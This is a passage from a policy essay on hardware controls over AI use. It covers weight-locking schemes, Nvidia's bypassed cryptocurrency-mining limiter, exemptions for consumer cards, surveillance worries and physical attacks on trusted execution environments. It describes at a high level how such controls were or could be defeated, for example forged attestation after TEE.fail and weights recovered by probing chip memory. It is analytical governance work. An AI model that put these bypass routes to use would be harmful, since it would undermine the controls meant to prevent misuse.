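Google sells something close to controlled deployment. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in August that Google's Gemini models could run on customers' own premises, with protected environments on both the main processors and the AI chips. One version supports a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to Google Cloud, the customer has to buy a certified Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 chips and give Google its identification numbers. A Google technician then installs the software on site. The server must stay connected to the internet, and its protected environment shuts down if Google loses contact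 with it for more than 30 minutes, so a stolen server would soon stop running the model.

The 30-minute limit would not work on a machine that is always offline, which is what some customers want. Cirrascale, a cloud company that offers Gemini on Google's platform, says customers can run Gemini with no outside connection. Google's product shows that the key exchange works for a small number of identified customers with expensive servers, but it gives little evidence of how well the lock would hold up against thousands of owners trying to break it.

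Researchers have tried to build similar locks for ordinary devices, where the graphics chip usually has no protected environment. In *Amulet* (2025), the main processor's trusted execution environment receives the key, decrypts the weights and disguises them. The graphics chip does the heavy computation on the disguised weights, and the protected environment then converts the results into a usable answer.

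*LLA* (2025) shuffles some of the values that pass between a model's layers in an order set by a secret key, and small circuits in an approved chip undo the shuffling. The developer can send the altered model over a public channel, because it performs much worse with the wrong key. *Authority Backdoor* (2025) trains a model to work only when a signal from a particular device accompanies the input. In one test, a small image classifier was right 94.13 percent of the time with the signal and 6.02 percent without it. Random guessing among the ten categories would have been right 10 percent of the time. Such a classifier has millions of weights and a large language model has billions, so the result is only weak evidence that the method would work on a chatbot.

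A more drastic approach is to build the weights into the chip's transistors. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes chips from Taalas that each run only one model. They produce about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times as fast as a graphics chip. The owner has no separate file of weights to copy, but every new model needs a new chip.

Locks that use only software have a worse record. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can extract weights released with TaylorMLP, a prominent method of publishing weights in a protected form.

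### What remains unsolved

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* asks how developers could distribute a model so that it runs only on approved chips, with a licence that the chip verifies. It also points out that independent researchers had hardly tested the protected environments on AI chips, although they had found numerous weaknesses in older ones on ordinary processors. Tamper-proof enclosures are difficult to combine with fast AI chips because the chips need powerful cooling and high-speed connections to other chips, both of which have to pass through the enclosure.

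The newer Blackwell chips have reduced one of the listed problems. Early protected environments mostly covered one AI chip at a time, which ruled out the largest models, but Blackwell chips also protect data on the links between chips.

Nvidia's design does not protect against physical attacks, side channels (clues such as timing or power use that reveal secrets), or faulty code inside the protected environment, according to the company's *Trust & Threat Model*. A dishonest or hacked administrator of the key-release service could also give away the key. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that someone who probes the chip's memory directly can still recover readable weights.

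For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts from industry, government and research. The experts ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights eighth among their most important priorities. Such a module still has to be designed and built.

### Who would choose to lock a model

Companies with closed models have a commercial reason to use the lock. Google Cloud says that organisations that had to keep their data on their own premises could not previously use the latest AI. A locked model lets Google sell to them without handing over its weights. But this puts copies of the model in customers' buildings, which adds places where it could leak. The lock reduces misuse only if the customers would otherwise have used an unlocked model, or if a developer locks weights it would otherwise have published.

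Locking an open model to approved chips would give its developer a way to charge for it. Published weights are hard to sell because anyone can copy them, but a developer could sell a licence for each device that runs a locked model. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes such licences for consumer devices. A developer worried about misuse might also prefer a lock to training the model so that its safeguards survive retraining. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) urges developers to invest in safeguards for open models but describes the methods as early-stage and technically demanding.

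But the developer would lose much of what makes open models popular. Customers could no longer run the model on any machine they liked or freely adapt it, and outside researchers could not examine its weights. A rival that still published its weights would attract users who cared about this.

Ammann and Dalrymple think companies are unlikely to develop hardware controls by themselves, and propose a three-year public programme costing about $30 million. Gomes considers adoption a bigger obstacle than engineering. He suggests that chip makers might accept one international standard to avoid many conflicting national rules, especially if governments let them export compliant chips more widely. These measures would help to get the controls built into chips, but would give developers of open models no reason to use them.

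Governments could require models to be locked to approved chips. A US rule of January 2025 came close to this for some data centres abroad. From 2026, data centres in certain countries that ran the most advanced closed models would have had to protect the weights even from employees with physical access to the machines. The rule did not cover models that anyone could download, and the government withdrew it in May 2025. A new law could require American developers to lock their open models, but the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese and would be as easy to download as before.

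## Use limits in consumer graphics cards and Nvidia's mining limiter

A person who downloads an unlocked model still needs a chip to run it, and at home that is often a gaming card. The Chip Security Act would not cover these cards, but a government could in principle require limits on them too. Nvidia has already tried one such limit, for its own reasons, by slowing down cryptocurrency mining. It began with one new gaming card in February 2021, later extended the limit to nearly every model in the RTX 30 series, and dropped it in October 2022.

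### Slowing down the miners

Miners of Ethereum, the second most valuable cryptocurrency, used to earn new coins by guessing numbers. A miner's computer combined a guess with data about recent transactions and put the result through a fixed calculation. If the output fell below a target, the miner earned the coins. Otherwise the computer guessed again. The number of guesses per second is called the hash rate.

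Graphics cards are good at mining cryptocurrency. In early 2021 a single top card could earn about $15 a day, according to *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021). Professional miners bought cards by the pallet, which left gamers with shortages and high prices.

Nvidia announced its response on 18 February 2021 (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). The driver for the RTX 3060, which went on sale a week later, would detect "specific attributes" of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut the card's hash rate, or mining speed, by about half. A driver is the software that lets a computer use the card. Nvidia would also sell miners a separate line of cards without display outputs.

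Wuebbling did not name the attributes, but Ethereum's algorithm had an unusual pattern. The card first stored a table of data, which took up about 4 GB at the time. For each guess it then read 64 blocks of 128 bytes from the table, and each read determined where the next one would be. Smith and Cutress give a rate of 98 million guesses per second for the RTX 3080, so that card had to read

98 million × 64 × 128 bytes ≈ 800 GB per second.

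Ethereum mining reads roughly as much data as the card's memory can deliver, in small pieces from scattered places, for hours. Games seldom use memory this way, so software that monitored memory traffic could detect a miner. Smith and Cutress thought that detecting Ethereum was "easy enough", but they expected miners to defeat the limit by altering the driver.

Nvidia tried to prevent this with the same kind of signature check that protects AI chips at start-up. The card accepted only firmware and drivers that Nvidia had signed. When journalists doubted that a driver could enforce the limit, a company spokesman replied that the limit did not depend on the driver alone, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*.

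Nvidia extended the limit to new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards from late May 2021, as Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. These models had first been sold without it, so the new cards' boxes carried a "Lite Hash Rate" label. Cards already sold kept their full speed. Smith and Cutress point out that Nvidia had little choice, because owners could keep their old drivers. PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* adds that slowing cards that people had bought for mining might have led to legal trouble.

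### How the limit failed

Nvidia itself created the first way around the limiter, within three weeks of the launch, by releasing a driver for software developers that lacked part of the limiting code (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). The card accepted the driver because it had a genuine Nvidia signature. Nvidia withdrew the file, but people already had copies, and the signature had no expiry date. The mistake would have done less damage if the signature had expired after a few months, as the flexHEG designers propose for their firmware.

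The driver only partly defeated the limiter. It worked only on Windows, while most industrial miners used Linux. Some other checks still worked, including one on the width of the connection between the card and the computer. Miners often attach many cards to one machine through narrow connections, which gamers rarely do.

Makers of mining software then found ways around part of the limit, and by August 2021 they had recovered about 70 percent of a card's full speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022). Some miners used the capacity that the limit left idle to mine a second cryptocurrency at the same time.

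On 7 May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced software that restored full mining speed on all but two of the limited models. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports that independent testers confirmed this on an RTX 3080 Ti, which reached 117 million guesses per second instead of 85 to 88 million. A few owners of other cards saw no improvement. The limit had lasted just over fourteen months and had been weakened for most of that time.

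Miners had a strong incentive to bypass the limit. Smith estimated that an RTX 3060 without it could earn a profit of about $5 a day. Running at half speed would reduce that by at least $2.50, so a business with 1,000 cards would lose more than $900,000 a year. Most miners did not need to understand the limit to bypass it, because they could install a program someone else had written.

Ethereum changed its system on 15 September 2022 and stopped paying miners for guesses. About a month later, Nvidia removed the mining limit from its drivers without mentioning it in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022).

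It is hard to tell how much the limit helped gamers. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reported that card prices had been falling steadily since about the start of 2022. The fall began before the full bypass appeared, but mining had also become less profitable as cryptocurrencies lost value. The limit probably made the cards less attractive to miners for a year. Even an imperfect limit could do that, because a business will buy a different card if it can earn more with it.

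### Why harmful AI use is a harder target

Ethereum mining was about as easy a target as a use limit could have. Every miner had to run the same algorithm, because other computers in the network rejected results from a different one, so miners could disguise the work a little but could not replace it. Nvidia also wanted to discourage all Ethereum mining on these cards, so the driver did not have to distinguish between miners with different purposes.

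A person running an AI model isn't limited to one calculation. They can choose among thousands of models, store the weights at 4 bits or 8, and use different programs, and these choices change the pattern of memory traffic. Nvidia also designed its gaming cards to run AI. Wuebbling's announcement lists DLSS, which uses AI to enlarge game images, among their intended features. A driver that slowed down all AI work would therefore slow down games. A driver that slowed down only harmful AI work would have to distinguish a thief from a bank's security team, though both ask the same model the same question.

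A narrower limit could block particular models that a government considered dangerous. Nvidia's limit was similarly narrow, targeting Ethereum's algorithm and close relatives of it. Miners could still earn other coins at full speed, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022). Someone with a blocked model could switch to one that wasn't blocked, or retrain theirs slightly, which would change the weights and defeat a check for exact copies.

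Halving a miner's speed removes much of the profit, but a person planning an attack doesn't need a profit and could accept the delay. A home computer that could answer a day's hundred questions in under an hour and a half would still need less than three hours at half speed. An effective limit would have to stop the card almost completely, as an expired licence would, so every false alarm would leave an honest owner with a nearly useless card. A false alarm from the mining limiter would only have halved the card's speed in one program.

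An AI limit might have an advantage over the mining limiter because few people would make money by defeating it. But many hobbyists, researchers and small companies would want full use of their cards, and some of them have the skill to write a bypass. If they published it, a terrorist could install it as easily as miners installed NiceHash's software.

### The case for exempting consumer chips

The designers of flexHEG considered whether to put guarantee processors on consumer chips, and Aarne and Petrie conclude that governments could probably exempt these chips. They accept that the best gaming cards are not dramatically weaker at AI than the best data-centre chips and are arguably better value, but their main worry is large clusters. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would probably notice a company that filled a data centre with gaming cards, and larger collections would be easier to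 spot. If necessary, officials could ask distributors to prove that a random sample of cards had gone to ordinary customers.

These measures would not find a person with one card, and Aarne and Petrie expect malicious people to keep using consumer chips to run and adapt models. They think such people would seldom be a serious threat, because under their plan the weights of powerful models would stay on protected chips. That would require developers to stop publishing capable models, which they have not done.

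Aarne and Petrie would not restrict consumer chips even if small amounts of computing power turned out to be dangerous. They think that most rules against misuse, including licences and location checks, would suit such chips poorly. Governments could not realistically recall the cards already in people's homes, so limits on new cards would hardly hinder a determined person. They therefore judge that the administrative burden, lost trade and reduced access to computing would outweigh the benefit. They would leave the job of stopping such people to the police and intelligence services, which could use AI themselves.

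Under their plan for older data-centre chips, governments would count and register the chips and recall some to fit guarantee processors. Aarne and Petrie think a count could find nearly all of them, because fairly few multinational companies own most of these chips and already keep records for export rules. Gaming cards, by contrast, are in millions of homes, and their owners can sell them to strangers for cash.

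### How long the old cards would last

An illustrative calculation shows how slowly a rule for new cards would take effect. Suppose that every card sold after a certain date has a perfect control, and that owners throw away a fifth of the remaining older cards each year. The share of old cards still in use is then

share left = 0.8ⁿ after n years,

which gives 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, or about a third, after five years. The table applies this to an invented starting stock of 100 million cards.

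| Years after the rule | Share of old cards left | Old cards left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 percent | 80 million |
| 5 | 33 percent | 33 million |
| 10 | 11 percent | 11 million |
| 20 | 1 percent | 1.2 million |

A rule meant to reduce the total computing power outside the system would be working well after ten years. But an individual needs only one card, and could get it almost as easily with 11 million uncontrolled cards in circulation as with 100 million.

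The real decline might be slower. If new cards blocked uses that people wanted, old ones would become more valuable, and owners would repair or sell them instead of throwing them away. Buyers could also stock up between a rule's announcement and its start. A government could offer to buy back old cards, but at $500 each the 33 million left after five years would cost $16.5 billion, and the people who most wanted to keep an uncontrolled card would not sell.

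Old cards lose some of their value for AI because they have less memory than new ones and software makers eventually stop supporting them. But models of a given size keep getting better, so an old card can run more capable models each year until it breaks.

### Locked consoles and limited mechanisms

Aarne and Petrie suggest a cheaper measure for new chips. A government could encourage companies to sell most consumer AI chips in a restricted form that, like a video game console, makes it difficult to run arbitrary software. It could put a small tax on chips that can run any program, or on chips with very fast connections to other chips. Most gamers would then buy the cheaper, locked version and lose little.

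A console runs only approved software, as some phones do, so it does not have to detect harmful use. If a chip were locked in the same way, its owner could run a downloaded model only if the maker had approved a program that could load it. The maker would have to be strict, because one approved program that accepted any model file would let every owner run any model.

A person could still get an unlocked chip by paying the tax, and if students and researchers could afford it, so could someone planning an attack. Aarne and Petrie mainly hope to make it harder to stockpile chips, since someone buying thousands of unlocked ones would pay the tax on each and stand out among the buyers.

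Some gaming cards are suitable for heavy AI work, so Chinese companies could use them in place of the data-centre chips they cannot legally buy, as IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* explains. The United States might therefore extend its export controls to more gaming cards. CNAS thinks limited mechanisms on the cards may be useful if that happens, but it would prefer chip companies to avoid the problem by making their consumer chips more different from their data-centre chips.

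Nvidia tried to separate its customers in this way with its mining cards. By Smith and Cutress's figures, the best mining card made 86 million guesses per second and used 320 watts, while an RTX 3080 made 98 million and used 224 watts. Miners therefore had a reason to prefer the gaming card, which they could also resell to gamers, unless the mining card was very cheap. Smith and Cutress still expected the separate cards to have a more lasting effect than the limiter, because Nvidia could decide how many chips to sell to each group.

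To separate gaming hardware from AI hardware, companies would have to make gaming cards worse at AI. Slowing the connections between cards would hinder only large clusters. Reducing the cards' memory would limit the models that one person could run, but it would also affect demanding games, video editing and scientific work, and buyers could turn to computers such as Apple's, whose processor and graphics chip share a large memory.

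### Privacy and the abuse of control

A control that could detect misuse on a home computer would have to examine what its owner was doing. Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, sees this as a fundamental problem with controls on AI chips in general. He grants in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that chips that checked for malicious use would have the advantage of relieving developers of open-weight models of any duty to monitor their users, which those developers cannot do anyway. But he argues that such a mechanism would at least be a "government-mandated security vulnerability" in all frontier AI hardware, and at worst would let the government watch all AI computing on those chips.

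Ball gives the example of telephone networks. American law requires telecommunications companies to build in access for police wiretaps, and according to news reports he cites, Chinese hackers broke into American networks at least partly through that access. A check built into every AI chip could give hackers a similar way in.

Ball also warns that such controls could drive AI use into an underground market, since people can already run sophisticated models at home. In a small example from the mining limiter, PC Gamer reports that some programs advertised as removing it were malware, so miners who tried to get around the limit risked infecting their computers.

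Other critics expect hardware controls to be used beyond their original purpose. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* compares them with facial recognition, which a police force might introduce to find missing children and later use for mass surveillance. With effective hardware controls, a government could monitor or shut down any computing it found inconvenient, including the ordinary business of companies it did not favour.

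Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and objects to built-in controls that could turn off a chip without the user's knowledge and consent. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that the statement followed a summons from a Chinese regulator. Nvidia had a commercial reason to be firm, because customers in China would be unlikely to buy chips that they thought the US government could switch off. The mining limiter does not contradict the statement, because Nvidia announced it and could not use it to turn a card off. But it shows that Nvidia was willing to restrict how customers used a card when that suited its business.

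Supporters of chip controls answer that surveillance is unnecessary. CNAS proposes that users prove claims about their work without revealing their data, much as flexHEG's signed records would allow. Such proofs suit a developer who answers to a regulator, but they would not reveal misuse by a home user. CNAS also notes that people already accept controls inside their own devices, such as the security chips that many online games use to prevent cheating.

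Aarne and Petrie answer the fear of secret back doors in more detail. They mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They propose that the designers of a guarantee processor justify each choice in an international review. If rival blocs of countries still distrusted each other, each could supply its own processor, and the chip would work only when the two agreed. If one bloc tried to use a back door in its own processor, the other's processor would block it. The second processor might raise the added cost of security from, say, 5 percent to 10 percent.

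Such a design would not protect owners from rules that the governments had agreed on openly. Aarne and Petrie distinguish rules that bind every user equally from discretionary powers to restrict or shut down a particular person's chips. Discretionary powers are easier to abuse, because an official could use them against a journalist or a political opponent. But a government would need them to disable a known terrorist's chip, because a rule that applied equally to everyone could not single out one person.

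In July 2026, Scott Alexander defended chip regulation against critics of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Under that proposal, known as Plan A, the United States and China would agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and either government would eventually be able to halt the chips in the data centres. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares this with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies have to register and pass inspections. The rules annoy doctors and patients but have not turned the country into a police state.

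Alexander argues that much of what the critics fear already exists. He cites a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026 that killed eight people. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account months earlier because of posts about gun violence. According to reports he quotes, about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, but the company's leaders decided the posts did not show a credible or imminent plan. The case is evidence that companies already monitor their users. It also suggests how hard it would be for a chip to judge the same posts, since OpenAI's staff had to debate what to do even though they had the user's account and time to discuss it.

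He defends Plan A partly on the grounds that it would not regulate home computers. He notes that an H100 costs about $40,000, so a laptop doesn't contain one, and nobody would need a licence for a laptop or a phone. Plan A would restrict consumer hardware only if production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, which at present growth rates would happen in the mid-2030s. Governments might then tax or cap consumer chips, or have companies redesign them so that they could not train AI. These measures would be meant to stop a government from secretly training a frontier model on home computers, which would take an estimated 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. A block on training would not stop a person from using a model they had already downloaded.

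To deal with downloaded models, the United States and China would ban the training of new open-weight models from 2030 under Plan A. Alexander concedes that this would be a real loss of freedom. No one would search people's computers for existing models, so anyone who had downloaded one by then could keep using it.

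## Physical attacks on secure chips

Miners defeated Nvidia's mining limiter with software and did not need to attack the card physically. A control on AI use would probably rely on the stronger protections in data-centre chips such as Nvidia's H100, which include fixed keys, secure boot, remote attestation and trusted execution environments. Nvidia sells these features as confidential computing, which it built to protect a cloud customer from a dishonest cloud operator. A control on misuse would have to hold against the chip's owner, who can take the machine apart in private.

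### The attacker Nvidia planned for

If a drug company rents an H100 to analyse patients' records, the cloud company's administrators could ordinarily read the data, because they run the machine. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. Nvidia publishes few details of how it works, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the system from experiments and Nvidia's patents. The design assumes that a dishonest operator may control the operating system and start-up firmware, watch or alter the traffic between the main processor and the AI chip, reinstall the chip's firmware, and unplug the chip. The records stay secret because the processor and the chip encrypt what they send each other, and the chip starts only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

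The design does not cover an operator who switches the machine off, or an attacker who opens the chip's package and probes the connections inside. Gu and colleagues consider such probing difficult, because modern chips have many dense layers and the attempt would probably ruin the chip.

NVIDIA's threat model excludes physical attacks, but the company writes on its developer site that the protected environment blocks "anyone with physical access to the servers". That claim is fair for an attacker who taps the connection between processor and chip, but overstated for one with a laboratory.

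AMD's equivalent technology makes a similar assumption. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), the customer does not trust the software the cloud company runs, but trusts the company not to attack the hardware. This is reasonable for a large company with guards and a reputation to lose. The assumption fails for a chip in a private home, where the person who has the chip is the one the control is meant to stop.

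Petrie and Aarne point out that protected environments make it harder to fake a record of past work but do not stop an owner from running other software outside them. Monfared and colleagues report that the H100 keeps no sealed log of its use, and that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress its activity counters. A licence or meter would therefore need new protections, even on a chip that already supports confidential computing.

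Nvidia's B100 closes one of the gaps in its predecessor, the H100, by also encrypting the chip's own memory, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). But Nvidia's protection still works only alongside a main processor with its own trusted execution environment, such as Intel's or AMD's, and attackers have had the most success against those environments.

### The record of Intel and AMD processors

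Intel's older design, SGX, protects a single program. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents. Researchers have broken all three. Ansari calls the history of SGX cautionary and lists the attacks Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk adds Downfall against SGX and CacheWarp against SEV-SNP in 2023, then TDXdown and Heckler against TDX in 2024. Also in 2024, HyperTheft extracted the weights of AI models.

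Makers can fix many such flaws with updates, and a remote service can refuse to work with a machine that has not installed them. An owner who works offline can skip the updates and is unaffected by the refusal.

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that need physical access to a server. According to SecurityWeek, WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on servers with an older type of memory. TEE.fail, published on 28 October, works on the current type and so affects the newest Intel and AMD protections. The attacker also has to control the server's operating system. A report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) estimates that an attack takes three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, estimates about 15 minutes.

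According to The Hacker News (2025), the equipment for the TEE.fail attack costs less than $1,000 and uses off-the-shelf parts. Earlier work had put the cost of a comparable set-up at around $170,000. The researchers obtained secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to sign attestation reports, in some cases from fully updated machines. They could then forge a report that passed Intel's checks at the highest level of trust. They could also run AI work outside the protected environment while the machine still passed Nvidia's attestation.

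The makers do not regard this as a fault in their products. In its 2025 security notice *TEE.fail*, Intel repeated that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. It had declined to list the two earlier attacks in the public catalogue of security flaws, but said that a different memory-protection mode could help. AMD also calls such attacks out of scope, and SC Media reports that neither company plans a fix for the TEE.fail attack.

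An update could not fully solve the problem. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the circuit that encrypts memory, which only a hardware change can correct. A better design is possible, since a version of SGX for consumer processors resisted this class of attack. But a company would have to build it into new processors, and the ones already in use would stay vulnerable.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, published in May 2026, describes an attack that uses only software and needs no physical access. It extracts a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The processor derives the key for its attestation reports from that secret. The paper also notes that AMD has selectively introduced fixes for some aspects of the earlier attacks on memory.

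### Which controls these attacks would defeat

The damage from a physical attack depends on where a control stores its secrets. A model locked to approved chips is the most exposed. An attacker who can forge an attestation report may obtain the key to the weights, and a single public leak would end the protection.

An operating licence could be safer if the AI chip checks it with its own circuits, because keys stolen from an Intel or AMD processor would not help the owner forge one. Those keys also would not help the owner fake a location check that the chip signs with its own private key. This suggests that TEE.fail would not work against these controls, but not that they would resist an attack designed for them.

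The price of the equipment would deter hardly anyone who already had the chip. An H100 costs about $40,000, so another $1,000 for equipment adds 2.5 percent, and the attacker can use the same equipment on the next machine. Skill is a bigger obstacle. Specialists from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix developed TEE.fail.

That obstacle may shrink. O'Gara and colleagues note that the microscopes and ion-beam machines used to examine and alter chips are getting cheaper, and that newer methods of extracting secrets from a chip's power use and similar signals use machine learning. But they also note that chips are gaining layers and their features are getting smaller, which makes it harder to find the right part of a chip.

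### Evidence of tampering

If a chip's owner may attack it, designers can make the chip tamper-evident or try to make it tamper-proof. O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-proof only if no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to defeat it. The same enclosure may therefore be tamper-proof against a burglar but only tamper-resistant, meaning expensive to defeat, against a government.

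Designs that reveal tampering are easier to build than designs that prevent it. Petrie and Aarne suggest using seals and round-the-clock cameras, as in the monitoring of nuclear material, and many data centres already have such cameras. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be hard to tamper with a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed.

A small calculation shows why the scale matters. If an inspector checks chips at random,

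chance of finding an altered chip ≈ 1 − (share of unaltered chips)ⁿ for n chips checked

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and its owner has altered 500 of them for a secret training run. An inspector who checks 100 chips at random has about a 99 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one altered chip. If the owner has altered only one chip, the chance is 1 percent. Random inspections can therefore expose a large secret project, but they would probably miss a lone attacker who has altered a single chip.

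Inspections would work much less well in private homes. If 100 million homes had one gaming card each, inspectors who visited a million of them would have only a 1 percent chance of checking a particular person's card, and nearly all the homes they searched would belong to people who had done nothing wrong.

Evidence of tampering also deters only people who fear discovery. O'Gara and colleagues use a CNAS classification of three types of attacker. The first spends little and is very anxious to avoid discovery. The second spends a lot but still wants to keep the attack secret, as a government might if it had signed a treaty. The third and most hostile type spends a lot and does not care who knows. A lone offender fits none of these well, because he has little to spend but may not care about discovery.

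*TEE Anchor* notes that physical attacks are harder in guarded buildings such as a cloud company's data centre, and proposes that an organisation vouch for its machines in addition to the machines' own attestation reports. That might restore some trust in attestation from a known company. But a person at home has no organisation to vouch for their machine, and a service that required one would turn them away.

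### Chips that defend themselves

Without inspectors, a chip has to react to an attack by itself, as flexHEG's sealed enclosure would. A mesh of fine conductors around the chip can detect cutting or drilling, because either changes the mesh's electrical properties. Other sensors can detect unusual temperatures, voltages or radiation.

Tamper-resistant enclosures exist for much smaller computers. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware. IBM and Private Machines make them. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers broke an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think that governments could probably defeat even the best enclosures. A criminal probably could not, so a tamper-proof chip is a more realistic goal against individuals than against states.

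A tamper-sensing enclosure is harder to fit to an AI chip because the chip needs so much cooling. Much of the research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other low-power chips, while Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Every opening for air or coolant is a possible way in for an attacker. The sensors also need a battery so that they keep working if an attacker unplugs the machine or intercepts it during shipping.

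Designers can avoid the battery with a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a secret key from tiny variations in the enclosure. Damaging the enclosure changes these variations, which destroys the key. But deriving the key can take seconds, which may be too slow to stop some attacks unless the chip also has active sensors.

False alarms would be a greater burden on the public than on companies. If each enclosure wrongly destroyed its chip once in 10,000 years of use, a company with 100,000 chips would lose about ten a year. At the H100's price, the lost chips would be worth $400,000, out of a stock worth $4 billion. If 100 million gaming cards had the same enclosure, 10,000 owners a year would lose a working card. Gamers also open their computers to clean them or replace a fan, so the enclosure would have to distinguish ordinary maintenance from an attack.

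A larger enclosure is quicker to develop. Petrie and Aarne consider enclosing a tray of chips, a rack, or in the extreme case a whole data centre. However, one successful break-in then exposes many chips, and technicians cannot easily replace a faulty chip inside a sealed rack. These drawbacks may be acceptable in data centres, but this approach does not protect a card in a home computer.

### How ready the hardware is

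In April 2026 Ansari assessed 20 ways to govern AI computing, from export controls to circuits inside the chip. Seven monitor how people use chips, six verify claims about that use, and seven enforce limits. He rated each on a four-point scale, and gave some two ratings because their simple versions are closer to use than their secure ones.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or product exists | Cloud billing records, on-site inspections, export controls |
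| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Identity checks on cloud customers, software location checks |
| Requires research and development | Plausible, but has no working prototype | On-chip metering, hardware off-switches, flexHEG records |
| Speculative | An idea without a clear way to build it | Chip-level limits on networking, training that several governments must jointly approve |

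The methods in the top row work through cloud companies, customs officials or inspectors, not through restrictions inside the chip. How close remote attestation is to being ready depends on the attacker. Ansari rates it near-term where it builds on existing commercial products, but as still requiring research where it must resist hostile owners with physical access to the chip.

The ratings are his judgement of published work, and he chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. Secret work by chip companies or governments might be further along.

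CNAS allowed 18 months to four years for developing on-chip controls. Adding four years for them to spread gives a total of five and a half to eight years. If a company had started in April 2026, the controls would be widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034. Ansari worries that this may be too late, because governments can demand such features only while a few companies make all the advanced chips. He thinks that leverage could fade by about 2032, or by 2036 on a more hopeful view.

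### Non-state attackers compared with states

Ansari divides attackers into three groups. Commercial firms that want to avoid licence fees or reporting rules would mostly look for flaws in software and firmware, which existing techniques can largely address. Well-resourced non-state groups in countries with lax enforcement could physically attack selected chips using tools that anyone can buy. Governments have specialised laboratories and could also plant a weakness in a chip during design or manufacture.

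He argues that protection need not be perfect. Breaking the control should cost firms and non-state groups more than complying with it, and an attack by a government should leave traces that inspectors can find later. He is also reassured that a laboratory cannot economically open thousands of chips one by one.

That reasoning applies to an organisation that would be allowed to use its chips if it complied. A terrorist who wants help with an attack has no legal option, so the cost of breaking the control should be compared with the cost of his other ways of getting the same help. The cheapest of these is usually an open-weight model on a chip without the control.

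Ansari's categories also leave out ordinary individuals, who have less money than the non-state groups he describes. Even modest protections might stop these individuals.

Ansari doubts that Petrie's off-switch design is strong enough for the middle group. Petrie's most ambitious goal for the switches is to resist a government that openly tries to unlock its chips. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per switch is a tight budget once designers add protection against attackers who measure power use or disturb the voltage. Space need not be the problem, because doubling the size of all 10,000 switches would only raise their share of an H100's transistors from 0.5 to 1 percent. But the protections also use power and take years of design work that the proposal does not count.

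He considers flexHEG's single sealed enclosure easier to harden, although one break-in would defeat it. Reusing the counters already on Nvidia's chips would be cheapest and, in his view, weakest, because they were designed to find faults. He would use the counters for now where companies cooperate, and develop sealed enclosures for treaties between states.

### What researchers want to build and test

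O'Gara and colleagues drew up a research agenda after a workshop in August 2024. Its main items on tampering are:

- Test existing parts, such as trusted execution environments, meters and secure memory, against an owner who attacks them. Their makers planned for other attackers.
- Try known anti-tamper methods on fast, hot AI chips. If chip companies will not cooperate, researchers could begin with reprogrammable chips.
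- Develop enclosures that release heat without weakening the barrier, and a standard like FIPS 140 that suits AI hardware.
- Keep the sensors powered during shipping and power cuts.
- Protect the connections between components, and have components refuse to work with unfamiliar partners. In 2023 there were reports of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI data centres.

They also suggest relying on the short working life of AI chips, about three years, so that attackers have to start again with each new design. This helps against a developer that must keep buying the newest chips, but not against an individual with an old one.

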